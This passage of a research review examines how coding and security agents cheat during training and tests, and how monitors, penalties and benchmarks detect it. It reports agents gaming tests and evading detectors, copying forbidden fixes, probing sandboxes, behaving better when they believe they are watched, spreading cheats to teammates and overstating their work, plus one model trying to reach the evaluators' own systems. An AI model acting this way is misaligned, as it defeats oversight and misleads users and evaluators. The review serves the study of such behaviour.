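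| Task | Monitor | Change in cheating with a simple penalty | Change with the improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | None | −86.2 points |

All the changes are relative to training without a monitor. On the medical task, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with almost no loss of performance. But at the threshold used to achieve this, the probe caught 75% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. That many false flags are tolerable when each one only discards a short answer, but they would waste much more work with a coding agent, whose attempts can run to a hundred commands.

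In the biography task, monitoring only partly made up for a badly weighted reward. Without a monitor, sources supported only 11% of the facts in the model's biographies. The improved judge raised this to 32%, but a model trained with a correctly weighted reward reached 49%. The probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged in training, compared with 68% in prepared examples. Wong and colleagues advise developers to keep fixing the training environment and not to treat monitoring as a substitute.

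### Detectors trained on observed shortcuts

Jiang and colleagues had more success with probes in the contest-problem experiments described in the previous section. They trained the probes on 133,009 labelled runs by the same model. When the labels counted both failed and successful shortcuts as cheating, the probes scored a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem at least 94% of the time. When the labels counted only successful shortcuts, the probes learned to treat failed ones as honest and scored the shortcut higher between 13% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

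As a penalty, the detector's score ψ, between 0 and 1, replaces the yes-or-no flag:

R = V − λψ

The next table covers models trained on two versions of each problem, one with correct visible tests and one with a test that only a shortcut could pass because its expected answer was wrong. The researchers then tested the models on new problems with correct tests.

| Penalty size λ | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Honest passes per attempt |
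|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The smallest penalty failed even though the detector worked. The detector gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so with λ at 0.5, a cheating pass earned 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 and a failure earned −0.08. Cheating still earned a higher reward than failing honestly, even when detected, as the earlier expected-reward calculation would predict. With λ at 1, the cheating pass led by only about 0.16, and cheating eventually stopped in six longer runs.

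Large penalties increase the harm done by false alarms. Jiang and colleagues also tested a rival probe, which read the model's internal activity after a question about its honesty. With λ at 10, late in training, this probe's penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99, about twice the reward for passing. The model increasingly submitted nothing, and by step 360, 90% of its attempts were empty and 2% were honest passes. A version of the probe trained on more complete labels avoided this collapse and kept honest passes at about 26%. Honest passes also fell under one of Jiang and colleagues' own detectors, from an average of 31% of attempts over the first 120 steps to 20% between steps 260 and 360.

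Training against one detector did teach the model to evade it. This detector looked only at the wording of the finished files. It initially ranked cheating solutions as more suspicious than honest ones 96% of the time, but this fell to 14%, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. Jiang and colleagues' main detector, which wasn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. Another detector also read only the finished files, but it checked their structure as well as the literal values in them. It held up for the 240 steps of the test, with cheating at 1.2% of passing solutions. A detector is easy to evade if it depends on something the model can change while keeping the shortcut, which evidently isn't true of every detector that reads only the finished files.

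The probes probably produced different results in the two studies because they were trained on different examples. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on deception in other settings, while Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on the same model taking the same kinds of shortcut. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own coding task, it suppressed the cheating too. The cheating disappeared when they repeated the three runs that had supplied the examples, although in new runs the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. Such detectors also transfer unevenly to other tasks. On a different coding task, one version of Jiang and colleagues' detector ranked cheating above honest work 92% of the time, but another did so only 63% of the time. A developer therefore needs examples of the specific kind of cheating, which may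 not exist until an agent has already learned it.

### Discarding flagged runs

Instead of lowering the reward for flagged runs, a trainer can drop them before calculating advantages, so the agent learns nothing from them. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, dropping runs flagged by the probe stopped the model's internal activity from shifting away from the probe. The model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed, and dropping runs flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

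Discarding answers labeled as cheating failed in four out of ten runs, even with perfect labels. The labels covered only answers that would not have passed without replacing the test function. Answers that replaced it but also solved the problem correctly stayed in the training data with full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the function, and on harder problems this became cheating.

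The same could happen with lookups. Suppose a trainer discards only the runs whose patch depended on the upstream fix. A run in which the agent opened the fix but then solved the bug independently would remain, and training would reinforce the lookup along with the rest of the run. To prevent this, the monitor has to flag every attempted lookup, whether or not it helped. Discarding runs also wastes scarce successes, because if the monitor wrongly flags the only passing run in a group, the agent learns nothing from that group.

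### Allowing the shortcut during training

Missed cheating may do more than inflate scores. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to a summary by Jose and Stastny in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces others.

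Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the available shortcuts in the prompt. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat were cheating nearly all the time. They then tested the models in unrelated situations, such as one where a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. Misbehaviour in these situations rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

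Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this spread. During training, the prompt tells the model that the shortcut is acceptable; one version used the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as tying the behaviour to a prompt that the model will not see in ordinary use. If the model cheats with permission, it is less likely to learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, inoculated models still cheated but scored about the same on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

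The permission apparently has to be present while the model learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried giving it in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking favourably. The model endorsed this view when questioned, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than models that had read no such documents. In a separate replication of Anthropic's study, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission in the prompt in the models they tested.

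Inoculation can also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but persisted when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not test directly. The finding matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

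In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer in a code-like format. If a monitor catches most cheating but not all of it, the few undetected cases among many honest runs might likewise leave a problem that ordinary tests miss.

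For a coding agent, inoculation is a poor replacement for a penalty because it allows the cheating to continue. It is also hard to combine with a penalty, since the prompt would permit the same lookup that the monitor punishes. The shortcuts in Jose and Stastny's study were ways of defeating tests, and it is unknown whether copying a published fix also leads to wider misbehaviour. It might be less likely to, since copying a fix is often acceptable in ordinary work.

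### Why the Qwen Team's results look better

In the Qwen Team's experiment, flagged passes almost disappeared, while most of Wong and colleagues' runs with simple penalties ended in cheating. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups measured cheating. Wong and colleagues checked each answer against the real tests and repeated each condition ten times. The Qwen Team counted cheating with the same monitor it used in training, so any cheating the monitor missed during training could also be missing from the count.

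The models also differed. Qwen-Turbo, whose size the Qwen Team doesn't give, passed about 60% of its training tasks, while Qwen3-4B could solve only about 20% of its problems at the start. An agent that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from cheating, which fits the finding about easier problems. Size is a less certain advantage, because a larger model may also learn subtler evasion. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, which is still small, their penalty reduced cheating from 95.9% of passes to 4.0%.

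Wong and colleagues' monitors also stayed the same for all 400 steps, whereas the Qwen Team kept adding patterns to its own as new shortcuts appeared. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a similar remedy, in which developers retrain the reward model on the agent's latest runs, but still calls keeping judges reliable through long training an unsolved problem. Updates aren't always necessary, since Jiang and colleagues' fixed detectors kept working for 360 steps, but those runs were short and offered only a few kinds of shortcut.

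The kind of evidence a monitor uses may matter most. Wong and colleagues' judge had to infer the purpose of a piece of code, and a model can write the same cheat in many ways. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* looks for logged events, which rewording can't hide, although it misses routes not on its list. No study has varied the evidence while keeping the model and the updates fixed. The Qwen Team could do so by training three agents, one with its full monitor, one with a monitor that never changes, and one with a judge that sees only the final patch, and then having people check a sample of each agent's runs.

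## How often agents look up answers when tested

Once training is over, a model earns no reward for looking up an answer during a test, but it may still do so out of habit or because it is stuck. Researchers have measured rates for individual models ranging from zero to about two-thirds of runs. The rates vary with the model and with the tools and rules the researchers gave it.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

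Gui tested whether models would look for an answer that wasn't there. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and none overlapped with the main public benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, removed all later commits, and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models attempted each task three times, and Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline.

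Nearly every model looked for the answer. The models typically tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. An agent might look for later commits with ordinary git commands or try to download the fix. It might then read git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to, and after that search the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. The table covers nine of the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks and leaves out a tenth, about a faulty build, because checking the installed software was part of that task.

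| Model | Tasks with any attempt (out of 9) | Tasks where it read git's raw storage | Tasks where it searched outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

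A task counts if the model tried to look up the answer in any of its three runs, so these figures are not shares of runs. Some entries are weak evidence. On one video-encoding task, the most suspicious thing GLM-5.3 did was list the system's installed libraries and headers, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. Other cases are much clearer. On a Linux task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a project at the base commit, and that the fix might still be in storage. It searched the storage, tried the network and looked for a second copy of the source code on the disk.

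None of the eight models tried to look up the answer when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or to add a missing label to FFmpeg's entry for an image format. On two of the LLVM tasks, seven of the eight models searched. Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the behaviour, but measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies between attempts. A task that models always fail has no variation, so the finding applies to tasks at the edge of their ability, not to impossible ones. The finding makes it more likely that the Qwen Team's pass rates understated how much retrieving a solution helped.

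### Where the habit comes from

Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. Two findings support this view. Models from different companies ran similar sequences of commands in the same harness and kept trying it even though nothing had leaked, and the Qwen Team's training experiments show that rewards can strengthen or weaken the habit.

Gui examined only finished models, so the study can't show when they acquired the habit of looking up answers. Programmers who are stuck on a bug often check whether a newer version has fixed it, and models train on a great deal of text by such programmers. In one FFmpeg run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the original project contained a fix and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a repair from the code. Gui describes no instruction that forbade the download. To find the cause, a developer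 would have to test a model before reinforcement learning, train one copy in leaky environments and another in clean ones, and then test both copies.

Gui also concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did not look at the answer in this test, but it behaved very differently when another group gave it a web search tool.

### Several rates from the same runs

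In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string called the flag. They count an agent as cheating if it searches for a published solution or reads the flag or grading files from its own sandbox. Researching a general technique is allowed.

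Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The researchers audited every run but excluded 23 from the results because one model had quit almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript first. A program then searched for suspicious commands that Claude had missed, because Claude tended to overlook cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. Claude reconsidered the disagreements, and a human reviewer settled any that remained.

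When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models tried to cheat in 167 of 506 runs (33.0%), and 21 of the 22 models (95%) tried at least once. Of the 210 runs that passed, 78 involved cheating, which is 37.1% of passes but only 15.4% of all runs. These figures all describe the same behaviour, but the percentage depends on whether it is calculated over all runs, passing runs or models.

Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues cite CAISI, which found it in about 0.3% of logs, and a study called Meerkat, which found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). They attribute part of the gap to their own broader definition, which includes failed attempts and counts a search as cheating if the query names the puzzle or the contest. Some earlier evaluations may also have told the models not to cheat.

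Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, with attempts in 65.2% of its runs. Differences between the two studies' tasks, tools or instructions could explain the contrast with Gui's result, but whatever the cause, a model's cheating rate in one set-up is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

### What a ban changes

The second set of instructions told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The third listed the forbidden acts, said the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

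| | No instruction | Simple ban | Ban with monitoring and a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Raw pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean pass rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The first column includes a lot of searching that nobody had prohibited, so it is weak evidence that models disobey. The 8.5% in the last column is much stronger evidence. In seven of those runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The bans mainly reduced web searching. Models probed the sandbox in 15 runs without an instruction, 29 with the simple ban and 20 with the strictest one.

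In Dreadnode's test, models often cheated on puzzles they could have solved honestly, which also bears on whether the Qwen Team's unmonitored model could have earned its flagged passes honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without an instruction, 11 of them by cheating, and 20 with the simple ban, none by cheating. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. Among the 21 models with valid runs in both conditions, cheating accounted for 75 passes without an instruction, and the ban produced 44 additional clean passes.

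If the same is true of software repair, the clean pass rate of an unrestricted model understates its ability, and the Qwen Team's monitor improved honest performance by less than the 20-point rise suggests. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so the totals are more reliable than the results for individual models. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance could change a model's score by about four of the 23 puzzles.

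### The UK institute's tests

In July 2026, AISI published its own results from cybersecurity tasks that had stated rules and a defined scope. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs (about 67), and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8% (about 37 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview.

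AISI used a language model to check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used known cases of cheating to estimate how many the monitor missed. Because the monitor still misses some cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. These rates are broadly consistent with Dreadnode's, where GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 30.4% of runs under the simple ban and 8.7% under the strictest one. In both studies, more capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat.

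The models often cheated without mentioning it in their visible reasoning, which favours monitors that check actions. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. By contrast, a year earlier the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked, although they used them in practice. A model may reject a strategy in general and still defend a particular action as within the rules.

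The most persistent attempt came on a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent gains the most from cheating when it has no chance of succeeding honestly.

Cheating can also make a score unusable. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Dreadnode's tests without an instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% if cheated passes counted and 35% if they didn't. Under the simple ban, it scored 87% without cheating, so an evaluator can't recover a model's ability just by subtracting the cheated passes.

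Neither study involved ordinary software repair. An agent solving a security puzzle is told to break into something, so probing the machine it runs on is closer to its task than it would be for an agent fixing a bug. Many of these puzzles also have published walkthroughs that are easy to find by searching for the puzzle's name.

### Tests on ordinary code

Evidence from software tasks is less uniform. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, that found one frontier model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful solutions instead of working it out. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the git history and the web. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a lower figure from Datacurve's *DeepSWE* benchmark project, which flagged between 18% and 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro for taking the fix from the git history. Datacurve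 counted only that method, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Earlier tests focused on grader gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes must have taken a shortcut, and researchers can detect this without a monitor. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions reduced cheating on this benchmark from over 85% to as little as 1%. This design would be hard to adapt to lookups, because a copied upstream fix satisfies both the instructions and the tests.

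*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this: extra hidden tests, a language-model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. They would probably add even less for detecting lookups, since a copied fix should pass them too.

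*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require a series of tool calls. The shortcuts included skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from data stored near the task, and tampering with functions used in grading. Kouremetis and colleagues report that rates of shortcut use ranged from 0% for the newest Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and note that the agents had no internet access. The type of task matters at least as much as the model. In its 2025 tests, METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks, but in over 30% on research engineering tasks.

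### The newest models

Models released in late 2026 appear to cheat less, at least those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that includes a test of reward hacking. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon also had a low rate, at 8.0%.

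Besides lookups, the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The average across these behaviors could therefore be low even if agents search for published fixes at a higher rate.

Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable's cheating on that benchmark occurred in two environments.

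The Goodhart Labs figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. At first, peralice suspected that the graders were raising false alarms, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code, which hid what the solutions were doing. A judge that relied on the agent's own account would have missed this. Fable also cheated on a separate speed-optimisation task with known grading flaws.

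### When the model knows it is a test

In the same post, peralice tested whether Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. The environment was a honeypot, a test with a deliberately tempting shortcut. One set of runs used the ordinary prompt, and the other began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

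The experiment was small and quick. It used one environment, and peralice chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect and called the findings very tentative. Still, a drop of 27 points is large, and it could be explained in two quite different ways.

Fable may behave better when it believes someone is watching. If so, tests will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs but only 10% of ordinary runs, it will cheat in 9.7% of evaluation runs and 31.3% of ordinary ones.

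The other explanation is that Fable took the sentence about measuring behaviour as a hint that the evaluator cares how the agent gets its result. If so, users could get the same improvement by stating their rules. Dreadnode's strictest instruction has the same ambiguity, because it both listed the forbidden acts and said that someone was monitoring them. The simple ban cut attempts from 33.0% to 18.6% without mentioning monitoring, so clear rules probably account for part of the effect. An experiment that varied the ban and the mention of monitoring separately could measure how much each contributes.

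Other work makes the first explanation hard to dismiss. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it. Some models also searched for grading files during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, another of its recent models. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a specific choice Mythos made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

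A low cheating rate in a test therefore has at least three possible causes: the model seldom cheats, it recognises the test, or it cheats in ways the grader misses. For lookups, test designers can make the test harder to recognise by using tasks that look like ordinary repair work, without an obvious honeypot. This is difficult, as Gui's DeepSeek example shows. The model guessed from the way the project had been copied that it was in a benchmark.

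### When agents see one another's work

All these tests give each agent a separate task, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied teams in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed an automated check without properly doing the task. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission.

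Seeing an accepted cheat had a much stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On new problems with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

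In experiments that changed only the label on a teammate's submission, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most also copied one marked as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents evidently still used the rejected submission as an example of how to pass the check.

Vaid's agents copied from what they could read during the task, so the result doesn't show that penalties fail in training, where a low score changes the model. It does mean that a team using a monitor should remove a flagged submission from the shared record rather than just mark it as rejected. The team should also remove any accepted cheats it discovers later, because other agents may already have copied them.

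If one agent in a team downloads the upstream fix and saves it in a shared folder, a second agent could copy it without making any forbidden request. A monitor that checks each trajectory separately would flag the first agent but count the second agent's pass as clean.

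## Benchmarks that grade how the work was done

Counting forbidden lookups uses only a small part of the trajectory, which also shows whether an agent planned, tested its changes, followed the user's rules and described its work truthfully. Several benchmarks from 2026 score these behaviors, but the scores are useful only if they add information beyond the pass rate.

### Comparing a run with other successful runs

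*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard for grading a run from other runs that passed the same task. The Microsoft team collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They kept only tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, 1,136 of them passing.

1. A program labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file can count as exploration before the agent edits it and as verification afterwards.
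2. The program merges passing runs into a tree. Equivalent actions, such as the same search with two different tools, become one point, and different routes to a fix become branches.
3. It compares a new run with the tree, which never includes that run.
4. It combines six measures, each out of 100:

quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages completed + 0.12 × order of stages + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

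Coherence falls when the agent returns to an earlier stage or retries blindly:

coherence = forward moves / (forward + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

For example, a ten-move run with six forward moves, two backward moves and one blind retry scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 out of 100.

Among the passing runs, 20.2% scored 70 or more ("Ideal"), 69.1% scored between 47 and 70 ("Solid"), and 10.7% scored below 47 ("Lucky Passes"). Sahoo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 47 using a different combination of measures, so the exact share of Lucky Passes means little.

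| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with little planning | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| Short run in which the agent never checked its fix | 19 |
| Different but valid approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Better tests could catch the 41 partial fixes, which are faults in the result, and the 15 valid approaches aren't faults. In the remaining 66 runs, or 5.8% of all passes, the score points to a weakness in the work that better tests might not reveal.

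The 15 valid approaches scored low because four of the six measures, worth 65 points out of 100, depend on similarity to the reference runs. Merging more runs into the tree lets it cover more approaches, but a new method will still match poorly.

The score separates models that look similar by pass rate. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9% of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed 77.3%, but only 0.5% of Opus 4.5's passes were Lucky, compared with 18.7% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-4o ranked last by pass rate but third by the quality of its passing runs. The quality ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rank third just because it solved only easy tasks. It is still unknown whether a high score predicts better work on new tasks. Sahoo and colleagues propose training one model on high-scoring passes and another on randomly chosen passes, but they haven't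 done so.

AgentLens would probably miss forbidden lookups. It labels the command that lists a project's history as ordinary exploration. An agent that found the fix in a later commit, copied it and ran the tests would never return to an earlier stage, so it would get the full coherence score. If the reference runs included the same lookup, AgentLens would count it as part of a known good process.

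### Seven measures of discipline

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) instead defines disciplined work in advance. It scores each measure from 0 to 1 and adds the scores using the weights in the table.

| Measure | Weight | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.15 | Writing a plan, dividing it into small tasks and following it |
| Verification | 0.15 | Writing tests for new functions, covering more of the code and testing each requirement |
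| Recovery | 0.20 | Few recovery attempts, varied strategies and little wasted text |
| Abstention | 0.10 | Stopping or asking when a task is impossible or ambiguous |
| Intermediate versions | 0.10 | Keeping the project working between steps and saving changes in logical units |
| Test assertions | 0.20 | More checks per test, with full marks at five |
| Exploration | 0.10 | Files modified / (files read + files modified) |

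The last formula shows how a process score can reward the wrong thing. An agent that reads nine files to find a bug and edits one of them scores 0.1, while an agent that reads none and pastes the upstream fix into one file scores 1.

The study ran 100 tasks with four harnesses, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash. One harness, Agent-Rigor, makes the model write a plan before it codes.

| Harness | Process score | Outcome score |
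|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Basic harness | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Agent-Rigor leads on both scores, but its developers also wrote the benchmark. Its process score is higher than the average of the other three, and about two-thirds of that lead comes from the planning measure, which rewards what the harness forces the model to do. Madiraju and Madiraju disclose the conflict of interest and say that the result is partly built in.

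The other three harnesses don't support a link between process and outcome. Agent-Skills had a slightly lower process score than the basic harness but a much better outcome score. Within a single harness, the process score hardly predicted which runs would succeed. The correlation was 0.05 for the basic harness and 0.12 for Agent-Rigor, and even the higher figure explains only about 1.4% of the variation in outcomes. RigorBench therefore mostly assumes that discipline produces better code. A direct test would compare one harness with and without the planning requirement, keeping everything else the same.

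### Obeying stated rules

A user's explicit instructions are a less debatable standard. The Chinese company MiniMax built OctoCodingBench after users complained about agents that finished the task but ignored instructions, such as by deleting files without backing them up first. Its rules come from the user's requests, the harness, files in the project and saved preferences. The accompanying paper, *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes 217 tasks with 7,098 yes-or-no checks. Three language models apply these checks to the whole trajectory.

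Models followed most of the rules but rarely all of them. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models in the paper, passed 85.6% of the checks but followed every rule in only 28.1% of tasks. MiniMax (2026) reports 36.2% for the same model in its announcement.

The all-or-nothing score is low partly because a task has about 33 checks on average. A model with an independent 98% chance of passing each check would pass all 33 only about half the time. At 86% per check, it would do so in fewer than 1% of tasks, so Opus 4.5's failures must be concentrated in some tasks. Neither score shows how serious a failure was, because a stray emoji counts as much as a lost file.

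A ban on opening the original pull request would suit this kind of checklist, but stating a rule also changes what the benchmark measures. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, which tests whether agents do more than a user asked, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the agent stopped working out the limits for itself when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. To measure how an agent behaves when users leave such limits unstated, an evaluator needs a separate test without the rule.

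### Checking the agent's report

The trajectory can also show whether an agent's account of its work is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which agents are asked to review every file in a collection and say how they did it. The five scenarios include a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files in each scenario fit together in each model's context window.

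A program counts a file as opened if one line unique to that file reached the agent. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A judge model then compared the final report with the list of unopened files. Of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything in 409, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59% to 96% across the 12 models.

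Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%. Honest reporting therefore didn't make the review better, but it let the user know that some files still needed checking.

These rates come from tasks made deliberately demanding because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions of real use. In the cases studied in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026), users needed an average of 4.3 further messages and almost 13 minutes to deal with a false report.

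OverclaimBench lets an agent read the files in any order and by any method, provided it reports truthfully what it covered. Unlike AgentLens, the benchmark therefore doesn't need a theory of how a good reviewer works. The report is also part of what the user receives, so a false report is a defect in the result as well as in the process.

### Scoring a run that used forbidden information

After a monitor flags a lookup, the evaluator still has to decide what to do with the run. In its audit, CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which is a sensible precaution before disqualifying a run.

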